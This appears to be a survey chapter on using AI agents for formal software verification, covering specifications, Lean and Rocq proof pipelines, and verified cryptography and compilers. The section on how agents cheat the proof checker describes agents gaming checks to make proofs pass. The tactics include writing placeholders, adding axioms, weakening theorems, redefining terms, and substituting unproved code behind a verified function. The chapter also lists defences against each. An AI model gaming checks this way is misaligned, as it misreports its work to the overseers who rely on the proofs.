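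In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) required a prover to show that each specification accepted every correct output in a large set of tests, and then looked for wrong outputs that it also accepted. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 of 164 problems, or 28%. But with the same prover, specifications written by experts passed the test of correct outputs on only 50 problems. The model's low score therefore reflects the prover's limits more than the quality of the specifications. The clearest failures were the 36 specifications that didn't compile.

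All of these tasks were small and had fairly complete descriptions, but real requests often leave out unusual cases. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), a model derived rules from a short request, and another model used them to write tests. Those tests caught 47% of the bugs that tests based on human-written rules caught. When the researchers told the model to list unusual cases, it invented some of the answers. One of its rules for reading Roman numerals would have rejected lowercase "iv", which the reference program accepts. According to *Intent Formalization* (2026), postconditions written by earlier models caught about one in eight real bugs from large Java projects.

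### Testing a specification

Developers can check a specification before relying on it by breaking the program on purpose. If they make a sorting routine drop its last element and the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak. *MutDafny* (2025) automates this for Dafny by planting many small bugs. The test can only expose gaps that match one of the planted bugs. For example, a specification that requires sorted output with the same length and set of values as the input will catch the dropped element. But it also allows the output [1, 2, 2] for the input [1, 1, 2], and developers won't notice this unless a planted bug miscounts duplicates. As *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out, catching a planted bug shows only that the specification rejects at least one wrong output.

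A prover can also try to prove that the code violates the specification on some input. If it succeeds, the code or the specification must be wrong. The nine false statements in Ganguly and colleagues' benchmark were found this way. This test can't detect a specification that is too weak, because a true statement, such as that an empty list is in order, can't be refuted. We also learn little from a failed attempt, since on the harder set of statements the system neither proved nor refuted 943 of 1,997.

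Assumptions need their own check, because anything follows from a contradiction. If a precondition requires both lo < hi and hi < lo, no input satisfies it, and every program meets the specification. To rule this out, developers can look for one ordinary input that satisfies all the assumptions. Finding one doesn't show that the precondition allows every input it should. For example, the letter "a" satisfies the case-swapping function's precondition, even though that precondition wrongly excludes "+".

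Test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs, can reveal whether a specification is too weak or too strict. For each vector, Feng and colleagues check that the specification allows the input, accepts the correct output and rejects other outputs. They give the example of a function that checks whether a list is a rotation of a sorted list. The draft specification required the list to have this property if the function returned true, but required nothing if it returned false, so a function that always returned false would have passed. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed the problem. On a laptop, these checks found 13 of the VERINA defects and all 18 of the CLEVER problems within a day. They missed the three wrong specifications that the system itself had written, which were too strict in unusual cases that none of the vectors covered.

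Human reviewers can notice that a theorem proves the wrong property, but they easily overlook a missing requirement. People had written the specifications in both benchmarks, and 28 of the 34 problems that Feng and colleagues found were postconditions that allowed wrong outputs. Writing the specification twice can help. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) has two AI agents formalise the same text independently and compares the results. A difference can reveal an ambiguity or a mistake, but the comparison won't reveal an error if both agents misread a sentence in the same way.

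### SymCrypt: from standard to Rust code

The most detailed account of these methods in production code comes from Microsoft, which is gradually moving SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, from C to Rust. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team from Microsoft, Google and several research institutions verified SHA-3, which computes digests, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both are in preview builds of Windows, according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. The team also verified the encryption method AES-GCM and several experimental implementations, including FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM, and the signature scheme ML-DSA.

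Researchers, or AI agents under their supervision, start by translating the standard's pseudocode into Lean. They translate line by line where possible, even when a shorter version would be easier to use in proofs, so that experts can compare the two side by side. The Lean version also runs as a program, so the team checks it against official test vectors. Finally, the team proves expected properties of the specification, such as that decryption reverses encryption. This can reveal transcription errors that review and testing missed.

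Separately, the tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. SymCrypt's engineers had ported SHA-3 and ML-KEM from C to Rust, and an agent wrote the Rust version of ML-DSA. Agents draft a theorem for every function stating what it should do, and people review the theorems about functions that other programs can call. Agents then write the proofs, but they may not change the specification, the assumptions or the Rust code without human approval. This restriction is necessary because, as Ho and colleagues observed, models still try to "cheat" by weakening the goal or adding unsound assumptions.

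The size of each part, in lines, shows how much people have to review:

| Algorithm | Text of the standard | Core specification | Rust code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 1,847 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 3,628 | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| AES-GCM | 6,978 | 205 | 3,194 | 21,815 |
| ML-DSA | 4,192 | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |
| FrodoKEM | 1,400 | 347 | 1,337 | 15,532 |
| Whole project | 25,729 | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

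The core specification has about one line for every six lines of Rust. Reviewers must also read the theorems about the public functions, but they can leave the 124,777 lines of proof to Lean's checker. Early in the project, verifying a single layer of ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to specify, implement and verify an additional algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. That review is now a substantial part of the total time, and the checker can't do it. These are the team's own estimates, but it has published the SHA-3 and ML-KEM proofs for others to check.

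The verification uncovered a bug in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code. The standard defines the output for one complete input, but SymCrypt also lets a program request the output in several pieces, which the standard doesn't describe. The team therefore had to specify the correct result for any sequence of calls. Its specification included a record of all the bytes that had gone in and come out so far. SymCrypt produces output in blocks of eight bytes. If one request ended in the middle of a block, the next request wrote out the rest of that block and then overwrote those bytes with the blocks that followed. Programs that requested all the output at once never triggered the bug, so checking the code against a specification copied from the standard would have missed it.

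A runtime check in ML-KEM required an intermediate value to be smaller than a certain limit, but the value could equal the limit. The agent found a counterexample and completed the proof with the corrected check. SymCrypt's developers had also caught the SHA-3 bug by comparing outputs with another implementation, and an outside audit had caught the ML-KEM error. In this case, the main benefit of the proofs is what they rule out for all other inputs, rather than the number of bugs they found.

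### Correct results that reveal a secret

The verification of FrodoKEM revealed a more dangerous mistake. When a FrodoKEM recipient decrypts a message, the program encrypts the result again and compares the new ciphertext with the one it received. If the two differ, someone may have tampered with the message, and the program must not return anything that depends on the decrypted secret.

The comparison function collects all the differing bits in a 16-bit number d, which is 0 if the two arrays are equal. It subtracts 1, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the lowest 8 bits. A result of 255 means "equal" and 0 means "different". For d = 0, the subtraction wraps around to all ones, so the function correctly returns 255. For d = 1, it correctly returns 0. But if each of the 16 bits differs somewhere in the arrays, d is 65,535. Shifting 65,534 right by 8 bits gives 255, so the function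 reports that the arrays are equal. The shift should have been 16 bits. A test that changes only the lowest bit would pass, but the theorem that the function returns 255 for equal arrays and 0 for all others can't be proved.

Here, a proof of functional correctness prevented a leak because the mistake changed the function's result. But a function can leak a secret even when it always returns the right result. Suppose a server checks a 16-byte authentication tag on each message, and the specification requires the check to return true exactly when the received tag equals the correct one. A loop that compares the tags byte by byte and stops at the first difference meets this specification, but it runs slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are correct. An attacker who can measure the difference in running time can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that takes longest,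 and move on to the next byte. Finding the whole tag takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, not counting repeated measurements, instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

To rule this out, the specification has to compare two runs of the program. Let L(k, x) be the sequence of branches and memory addresses that the program uses with secret k and attacker-supplied input x. The requirement is that

L(k₁, x) = L(k₂, x)

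for every x and any two secrets k₁ and k₂ that give the same visible answer. The loop violates this. If the attacker's guess begins with the right byte for k₁ but not for k₂, and is wrong overall for both, the answer is "false" in both cases but the loop runs longer for k₁.

SymCrypt's code is meant to take the same time whatever the secret is, but Ho and colleagues prove only that it returns the correct results and doesn't stop with an error. Its developers look for leaks on x86-64 processors by using fuzzing and symbolic execution on the compiled program. These methods can find known kinds of leak but don't prove that there are none.

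## Producing proofs with language models

After people have approved and frozen a specification, an agent can start on the proof. Wrong guesses do much less harm here than in an audit, because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs without taking up anyone's time. The agent can therefore fail many times before it succeeds.

### The proof-writing loop

First, a tool or an agent translates the code into the proof assistant's language, as Aeneas does for SymCrypt. The agent then splits the theorem into lemmas, which are smaller theorems that it can prove separately and combine later. For binary search, one lemma might state that the midpoint lies between lo and hi, and another that the discarded half can't contain the value. The model writes a proof of one lemma, and the proof assistant checks it. If a step fails, the model receives the error and revises the proof until the proof assistant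 accepts it or the attempts run out. Accepted lemmas go into a record that later proofs can use.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, illustrate the repair step with a lemma from elementary logic: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A failed attempt in Rocq could look like this:

```
Lemma swap (P Q : Prop) : P /\ Q -> Q /\ P.
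Proof.
  intros [HP HQ].
  split.
  apply HP.
```

The third line names the two known facts, HP for "P is true" and HQ for "Q is true". The command "split" divides the goal into two, first Q and then P. The last line applies HP, the fact about P, to the goal Q, so Rocq stops there and reports that it can't unify P with Q. Aria, the system that Kan and colleagues built, returns the line number, the error message and the goal that is still open. With this information, the model changes the last line to "apply HQ" and adds "apply HP" for the second goal, and Rocq accepts the proof.

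Some failures produce no error message. Some tactics search forever, so Aria stops any tactic after 300 seconds and reports a timeout. A proof may also fail because the lemma is false, perhaps since the agent forgot an assumption when it split the theorem. The agent then has to look for a counterexample and correct the lemma or the code instead of retrying the proof.

Splitting a theorem into lemmas also helps a model work within its limited context window. In the system from Ganguly and colleagues, an agent can hand a lemma to a sub-agent, which may make dozens of tool calls but can return just the finished lemma, so its failed attempts never enter the first agent's context. The hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents.

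### Translating Rust into Lean

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applied the loop to production cryptography. It verified parts of Plonky3, a Rust toolkit for building zero-knowledge proof systems, and RISC Zero, which produces zero-knowledge proofs that a program ran correctly.

A tool called Charon first converts the Rust code into a simpler intermediate language, which Aeneas then converts into Lean functions. Each Lean function returns a value, a failure such as an arithmetic overflow, or a marker for a computation that never ends. Anyone proving something about the function must therefore deal with overflow explicitly, which was the step missing from the proof of binary search. Aeneas relies on the Rust compiler's rules about which code may change a piece of memory, so it covers only safe Rust, where those rules always apply.

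For other functions, Klaus and colleagues used Hax, a tool that translates Rust into several proof languages. An independent analysis had found that Hax changes the meaning of some Rust code, so they used it only for simple functions with bounded loops. When a tool couldn't translate a function, they sometimes rewrote the function in a form the tool could handle. A proof about the rewritten function applies to the production code only if the two behave the same way.

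One Plonky3 function computes how far to shrink a table of values in one round of a protocol. In the simplest case, it takes the current height c, the final height t and a limit m, and returns the smaller of c − t and m. The team wanted to prove two theorems, that the result never exceeds m and that it never exceeds c − t. Both contained "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, until February 2026, when Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved them.

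For the first theorem, Aleph wrote two helper lemmas. One is that if a sequence of operations succeeds, its first operation must have succeeded. The other is that the smaller of two numbers is never greater than the second. Aleph also identified the assumption that c is greater than t as unnecessary. If c is smaller, the subtraction fails and the function returns no value, so there is nothing to prove.

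The second theorem does need that assumption, because 64-bit subtraction matches ordinary subtraction only when the result isn't negative. The published version covers only calls where no more input arrives before the final height. The code appears to stay within the same limit when more input does arrive, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

In the team's experience, AI provers reliably handled branches, simple inequalities and the routine clutter that translation adds. People still had to find the loop invariants and prove the harder algebraic identities, such as the one linking Plonky3's folding step to its mathematical definition. They also had to choose what to assume about components outside the translated code.

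Two short theorems are little evidence, and the division of labour has already changed. Ganguly and colleagues' system later proved about half of its test statements about programs translated by Aeneas, many of which contain loops. Agents wrote most of the proofs for SymCrypt. People still have to approve the choice of assumptions about outside components, because a bad assumption can make a proof easier, and a checker will accept that proof.

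### One step at a time or a whole lemma at once

There are two main ways to have a model write a proof. A search program can prompt the model for one step at a time and keep track of the alternatives, or a coding agent can take the whole lemma and choose its own steps.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof search program for Isabelle and reports tests on theorems from seL4. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on about 182,000 examples from seL4's existing proofs, each pairing a proof state with the step that a person took next.

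In each round, the program selects up to five promising states and uses the model to generate 128 possible next steps from each. Isabelle tries them all. If a step refers to a lemma that doesn't exist, the program substitutes existing lemmas with similar names. If a tactic doesn't fit the goal, the program tries other common tactics with the same lemmas.

The program then discards duplicate states and states for which it can find a counterexample. For one theorem about adding signed numbers, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44% led to duplicates, and 52% of the remaining states had counterexamples, which left roughly 2,250 to explore.

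To rank the remaining states, the program uses the probability that the model gave to each step on the way there. If a path has L steps with probabilities p₁ to p_L, its score is

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Dividing by L keeps the search from favoring short paths just because they are short. A path of two steps with probability 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.25, while a path of four steps with probability 0.6 each has 0.13. But the longer path scores higher per step, at −0.51 compared with −0.69. If the search fails, the program passes the 16 best states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that runs several automatic solvers.

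Aria leaves all these choices to Claude Code. The agent reads the source file, looks for useful lemmas, writes a complete proof and revises it after each rejection. It can retry up to 30 times and keeps its earlier attempts in memory. Kan and colleagues tested it on the four core modules of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Proofs about such programs are among the hardest in software verification. The agent had no access to the internet or the project's history, where it could have found the original proofs.

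| | Isabelle search on seL4 | Aria on Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral-7B, trained on seL4 proofs | Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training |
| What the model writes | One proof step | A complete proof of a lemma |
| Statements proved | 2,167, or 77.6% | 4,257, or 100% |
| Average time per proof | 139 minutes, though 58% took under 10 | 5.4 minutes of model time |
| What counted as success | Isabelle accepts the complete proof | Rocq accepts it, with no gaps, added axioms or altered lemmas |

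The 77.6% success rate is for benchmark theorems that were still valid. He et al. also report 692 failures, which would put the rate at 75.8%. Either figure is nearly double the 40.3% that Sledgehammer achieved alone. But the theorems the program proved account for only 36% of the lines in the human proofs, because it did best on theorems with short proofs. When the human proof had more than ten lines, the program succeeded about 20% of the time.

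Aria proved 79% of the Iris lemmas on the first attempt. The most difficult lemma took 28 retries, close to the limit, and the slowest took 4.7 hours. The run used about 380 hours of model time. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of parts of Rust's standard library, and all 318 lemmas in a library on regular languages, where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

These results don't show that a coding agent is always better than a search program, because the two systems worked on different theorems in different proof assistants, and Opus 4.7 is far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter model. A small model also has the advantage that a company can run it on its own computers without sending confidential code to anyone. Coding agents may do well partly because they can search the source files for the right names. On the theorems that the Isabelle search failed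 to prove in one test set, 61% of the errors came from names that didn't exist, mostly names of lemmas. Kan and colleagues report that their agent often began by finding a similar lemma and adapting its proof.

Both systems re-proved statements that people had already written and proved, so nearly every statement was known to be true, and the supporting definitions and lemmas were already in place. In Iris, experts had spent more than a decade dividing a difficult theory into pieces small enough to prove. Aria's perfect score shows that an agent can prove all those pieces, but not that it could have divided the theory into them itself.

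Memorization may also have helped, since the original proofs are public. Kan and colleagues note that Aria's proofs differ from the originals except in trivial cases, but a model can reproduce the idea of a proof without copying its text. They also tested Aria on 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved them all. These lemmas came from parts of Iris that already had Rocq proofs, so memorization could have helped there too.

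That test also suggests that Aria succeeds more often when the material is divided into smaller lemmas. The Rocq version has 49 lemmas, and Aria proved 76% of them on the first attempt. The Lean version divides the same material into 72 smaller lemmas, and Aria proved 90% of them on the first attempt. The change of proof assistant may explain part of the difference.

### Why whole repositories are harder

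*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 43 software projects translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. In its main test, code-and-proof mode, an agent receives the data types, the functions' names and types, and the specifications. It has 90 minutes to write the functions and prove that they meet every specification. In proof-only mode, the agent receives finished functions and writes only the proofs.

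The best configuration, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects in code-and-proof mode and 25 in proof-only mode. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 and 10, respectively. Ten projects were not completed by any configuration in either mode. GPT-5.5's code-and-proof run cost $2,865, or about $67 per project.

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. If its failures had been spread at random, it would have completed fewer than one of the 43 projects on average, because a typical project has about 60 specifications and 0.873⁶⁰ is about 0.0003. It completed 27 because its failures were concentrated in the other 16. In nine of those, more than ten specifications remained unproved, often because they depended on the same missing invariant.

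One project is a smart contract that works like a piggy bank. Every configuration proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the same six. Each of the 17 is a rule about a single call, such as one that forbids negative deposits. The other six concern every state the blockchain can reach. One requires the contract's recorded balance to equal the money it holds whenever no outgoing payments are pending.

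To prove this, the agent has to show that the rule holds at the start and that every possible action preserves it. Checking one call at a time isn't enough. But the rule doesn't cover states in which a payment is waiting, and the next action may begin in such a state. The agent therefore needs a stronger invariant that also covers waiting payments. As in the seL4 proof, the hard part is finding such an invariant, and trying the six theorems separately won't produce one.

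The completed projects had more shared structure. Agents' helper lemmas made up more than 70% of the proof text in a typical completed project, and in 80 of the 82 completed runs at least two specifications used the same helper. The other runs proved a specification about 80% of the time if it needed no helpers in one of GPT-5.5's solutions, but only 40% to 50% of the time if it needed a chain of four or more. Agents tended to settle on their code early and keep working on the proof when they got stuck, even when simpler code might have been easier to verify.

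In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one and proved that it met all the specifications. The simpler versions were correct but less efficient. Specifications without a speed requirement allow this, so developers who need fast code have to add one or supply the algorithm themselves.

The share of specifications proved can also be a poor guide to security. In a project that checks certificates, the best run proved 112 of 119 specifications, or 94%. Every configuration failed on the other seven, four of which concern wildcard names such as *.example.com. The rules for wildcard names help decide which websites a certificate is valid for, so an attacker could exploit a mistake there even with the other 112 specifications proved.

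Newer models have since overtaken the ones Ye and colleagues tested, and the weaker agents were still writing proofs when time ran out. A longer run with a current model would probably complete more projects. But more time and more agents don't help unless the agents can coordinate. When Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

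The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a graph of how theorem statements depended on each other. Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next, and the platform stored statements separately from proofs. In 11 days, they produced 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 theorems that the final proof uses. This account comes from Anthropic and includes no controlled comparison between the two setups. The task was also easier to define than most software verification, because the final theorem fits on one line and mathematicians had already published a proof to follow.

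### CompCert4Lean: moving a verified compiler in six weeks

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar way of coordinating agents on real software. Its team is different from the one that tested model-written specifications for C programs. In about six weeks, one expert directing many agents ported the verified core of the CompCert compiler, whose original modules have about 149,000 lines, from Rocq to Lean. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years, but its developers had to invent the definitions and proofs, whereas the agents could read them.

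The main risk was that one agent's mistake would spread. If an agent mistranslated the definition of computer memory, other agents would build hundreds of proofs on the wrong definition, and Lean would accept them all. The team therefore divided the compiler into 166 units and had agents translate the definitions and theorem statements first. Other agents compared these translations with the Rocq original before work began on most of the proofs.

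The first review found that 1,091 theorem statements had turned into "True". The files had still compiled without errors because a proof of "True" is always valid, but such a proof establishes nothing about the compiler. After repeated review and repair, agents proved the restored statements in parallel, with the expert guiding them through the most difficult ones. They eventually proved all 4,908 recorded obligations.

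The expert intervened 1,071 times. Almost 89% of the interventions concerned workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. But someone without that expertise might not have noticed when the agents needed redirecting, so these figures aren't evidence that a non-expert could have done the job.

The final theorem has the same form as the one Leroy proved for CompCert, but it doesn't show that the Lean definitions of C and of the processor match the Rocq ones. To check that, Wang and colleagues rely on the reviews and on tests. They compiled 18,807 programs with both compilers at the higher optimisation setting and found identical intermediate code after each of the nine stages they compared.

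GPT-6 Astra then had 24 hours to improve each version of the compiler without breaking its correctness theorem. Programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert, compared with 2.3% for the improved Rocq version. Each version had only one attempt, and some of the difference existed before the agent started, so this is weak evidence that agents work better in Lean. The more useful result may be that an agent could rewrite parts of a compiler for a day while the proof checker guarded against changes that would make it compile programs incorrectly.

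### How agents cheat the proof checker

A proof can pass the checker even if the agent didn't do what it was asked to do. If the agent can edit the whole file, changing the task may be easier than completing it. The agent might do this to pass an automatic test or by mistake, as may have happened with the 1,091 statements in CompCert4Lean. The same precautions work in both cases.

| What the agent does | Why the checker accepts the file | What prevents it |
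|---|---|---|
| Writes "sorry" or "Admitted" instead of a proof | The proof assistant treats the gap as an assumption | Reject these words and list every assumption behind the theorem |
| Adds the goal as an axiom | Axioms need no proof | Allow only axioms on a fixed list |
| Weakens or deletes the theorem | The remaining statements are true | Copy only the proof into a clean version of the file |
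| Changes the meaning of a word in the theorem | The theorem looks the same but says something easier | Forbid new definitions that change existing names |
| Proves a theorem about one function and runs another | The theorem is true of the first function | Forbid commands that swap in different code |

The most important of these measures is preventing the agent from changing the statement it has to prove. Ye and colleagues mark the places where an agent may write, then copy only the text from those places into a fresh version of the project, which discards any change to a theorem elsewhere in the file, and check the result. Aria instead blocks edits that add axioms or unfinished proofs, and checks after each turn that the lemma is still there and unaltered.

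An agent can also change what a frozen theorem means without touching its text. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, gives the example of a theorem that a number is the greatest in a set. "Greatest" normally means that the number belongs to the set and no member is larger. If the agent redefines it to mean only that the number belongs to the set, it can prove that 1 is the greatest number in {1, 2, 3}. Lwin's system rejects new definitions that change what the names in a theorem refer to. It also has a second agent review the proof without seeing how the first produced it, and ties the approval to a fingerprint of the exact file.

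Axiom lists work because Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other lemmas. Most projects allow only Lean's three standard axioms, which express ordinary principles of mathematical reasoning. In Vero, this check rejected 368 results. Most used a command that proves a statement by running compiled code instead of having the proof checker work through it. In one project, GPT-5.5 used the command to check that a rule held for each of 58 characters. The rule was true, and the command is a legitimate part of Lean, but anyone relying on the result would also have to trust Lean's compiler.

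Success rates can therefore depend on which axioms a benchmark allows. With GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, Lwin's system solved all 100 tasks in a software verification benchmark under the benchmark's own rules, but only 88 when proofs were limited to the three standard axioms. The other 12 were not necessarily the agent's failures, since some of the benchmark's existing lemmas have unfinished proofs or rely on compiled code.

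Some tricks neither add axioms nor change the theorem's text. An agent could define "less than or equal to" for decimal numbers so that it is true of every pair, and then easily prove any specification that uses it. Ye and colleagues use fixed rules to look for such definitions and have a language model judge most of the suspicious ones. That model can be wrong, so this part of the check is less reliable than the rest.

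The most deceptive case they found involved a function that computes the cost of the shortest path through a network. The agent defined the function, in effect, as "the lowest cost of any path, or 0 if there is none". The theorem that the function returns the lowest cost followed immediately from this definition. The agent then used a special Lean command to make the compiler run an ordinary path-finding algorithm instead, which the agent had proved nothing about. That algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 test networks, so testing did not reveal the switch. A stronger specification wouldn't have helped either, because the agent could have defined the function as whatever the new specification required. Vero now rejects any submission whose agent-written code uses this command.

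## Proving properties of compiled programs

The shortest-path trick worked because Lean checked a theorem about one function while the processor ran another. A good-faith proof about source code leaves a smaller gap of the same kind, because the processor runs machine code that a compiler produces from the source. Anyone who relies on the proof has to assume that the compiler preserved the program's meaning.

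Suppose a function overwrites a secret key with zeros just before it returns. The compiler may delete the overwrite to save time, because the program never reads those zeros. The C standard allows this because the program's output stays the same. A proof could correctly establish that the source code erases the key even though the compiled program leaves it in memory.

A verified program can still fail because of a bug in the code it depends on. *Why Lean?* (De Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompression always recovers the original data, for inputs under about a gigabyte. But *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The theorem about compression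 was still true, because it didn't cover the runtime.

Source-level proofs can also leave out the version of a routine that most people use. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents a system that verified a production implementation of ChaCha20 encryption. The proof covers the portable version but not the faster ones, which use processor instructions that operate on several numbers at once.

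A verified compiler such as CompCert ensures that properties proved about source code also hold for the machine code, but it supports only certain languages and processors, and most developers use other compilers. The alternative is to prove properties of the compiled program directly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues that this greatly reduces the trusted base because the proof doesn't assume a bug-free compiler. It also works for programs written in any language and for handwritten machine code.

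### Why machine-code proofs are so long

The corrected midpoint formula, lo + (hi − lo)/2, takes four instructions on a 64-bit processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions.

```
sub  a1, a1, a0
srli a1, a1, 1
add  a0, a0, a1
ret
```

The registers a0 and a1 hold lo and hi at the start. The first instruction replaces hi with hi − lo, the second halves it, the third adds lo, and the last returns to the calling function. A source-level proof only has to show that the result lies between lo and hi. A machine-level proof must also show that the program returns to the right address, leaves memory unchanged, and preserves the values in the registers the caller still needs. It must first show that the bytes at the program's address in memory encode these four instructions.

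Most of the extra work in proving properties of compiled code, compared with source code, comes from memory. In source code, writing to one variable normally leaves the others unchanged. In a compiled program, memory is one long row of bytes, and any write could in principle overwrite any object. If a function makes 50 writes and 20 other objects must stay intact, the proof has to rule out 1,000 possible overlaps. Separation logic, a method for reasoning about memory, avoids most of this work. The prover shows once that a piece of code touches only the memory it owns, which implies that everything else is unchanged.

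*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) applies concurrent separation logic to the compiled bytes of xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. One of its theorems is that after the command "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" on the screen. The kernel uses several processor cores at once, which makes the proof much harder. Claude Code wrote the proofs, but the researchers designed the overall plan and were heavily involved in the intermediate specifications. Their prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the logic.

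The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the researchers' machine model, which they had taken from an established public description of RISC-V. Proofs about machine code therefore still require trust, because they replace the compiler in the trusted base with a machine model that can have bugs of its own. The model also simplifies how one core's memory writes become visible to other cores. RISC-V allows more reordering than the model does, so the theorem may not hold on every chip that follows the standard.

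### Turning fuzz targets into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem reported machine-level proofs on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

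The project took its specifications from the fuzz targets that these libraries already had. To turn a fuzz target into a theorem, one replaces "the inputs that the fuzzer happened to try" with "every input". If P is the compiled program and |x| is the size of the input x, the theorem has the form:

for every x with |x| < 64 MB, P exits normally when run on x

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program if it fails.

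Claude then wrote a proof for the RISC-V version of each program, and Rocq checked it. The proofs cover 239 entry points. When a proof attempt exposed a bug, Claude repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is about 750,000 lines per entry point on average.

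Using fuzz targets makes it much easier to decide what to prove, because somebody has already chosen the entry point and written the code that calls it, and no expert has to define a crash. But the theorem is mostly about crashes. The wolfSSL flaw would have passed, because accepting a forged certificate doesn't crash the program. Developers can strengthen the theorem by adding assertions to the fuzz target. For example, a target for a compression library can compress its input, decompress the result and assert that it matches the original input. Proving that this assertion never fails proves that compression loses no data.

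### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

RBC-Ukraine reports that the project found hundreds of hidden bugs. In one, a counter in a decompression routine could drop below zero, letting the program write outside the permitted memory. Such a counter usually wraps around to a huge value, so if it tracks free space, it would indicate room for billions more items.

A proof attempt can expose this even if no test has reached it, because the prover has to show that the counter is at least 1 before the subtraction.

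Another bug, in an image decoder, needed an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers usually keep inputs small and limit memory so that they can run many tests per second, which would explain why nobody had found the bug. Its input was also near the size limit in the theorem, and a similar bug that needed 70 MB could exist despite a valid proof.

The other examples include an out-of-bounds memory read that occurred only after a certain sequence of file operations, a vulnerability in the widely used XML parser libexpat, and a logic bug that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. The logic bug shows that an agent, which has to understand the code to prove anything about it, may also notice mistakes that the theorem doesn't cover.

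### What the 239 theorems leave open

The 239 entry points are a small part of OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic's own tests use about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz repositories with roughly 7,000 entry points, so the proofs cover about 12% as many libraries and 3% as many entry points. The proved ones may also be easier than average. In those tests, Claude Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, with one run per entry point. The no-crash theorem is false for any entry point that crashes until someone fixes the code.

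Each theorem also describes a program that starts fresh, makes the calls in one fuzz target and exits. A real application may call the same library hundreds of times, in a different order, with data left over from earlier calls. The bug that depended on a sequence of file operations suggests the order can matter. Proving each entry point safe separately doesn't establish that every combination is safe.

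A more awkward limit is that the proofs cover only RISC-V programs, while most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors. The programs are also single-threaded, have all their library code built in, and run on a model of Linux. Anyone applying the result to an x86 version has to assume that it behaves like the RISC-V one, which brings back much of the trust in compilers that the method was supposed to remove.

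That assumption can fail even when both compilers are correct. C lets each compiler decide whether the type char, which holds a single byte, can be negative. It normally can on x86 but not on RISC-V. If a program uses a char holding the byte 200 as an index into a 256-entry table, the RISC-V version reads entry 200, but the x86 version treats the byte as −56 and reads memory before the start of the table. A proof that the RISC-V version never does this would be valid, but it wouldn't cover the x86 version.

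Leip's project at the security firms Zellic and V12 works instead on x86, which is notably harder to model than RISC-V. On 30 October, it published what Leip believes to be the first machine-checked proof covering a complete run of an ordinary 64-bit x86 Linux program, including the standard C library. But the proof covers only one program, compared with 123 libraries in the larger project, and nobody has yet shown that the larger project's methods transfer to x86 at a similar cost.

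### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind published a proof of a much stronger property for a single program. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AlphaProof Code, a system of agents, verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's protocol.

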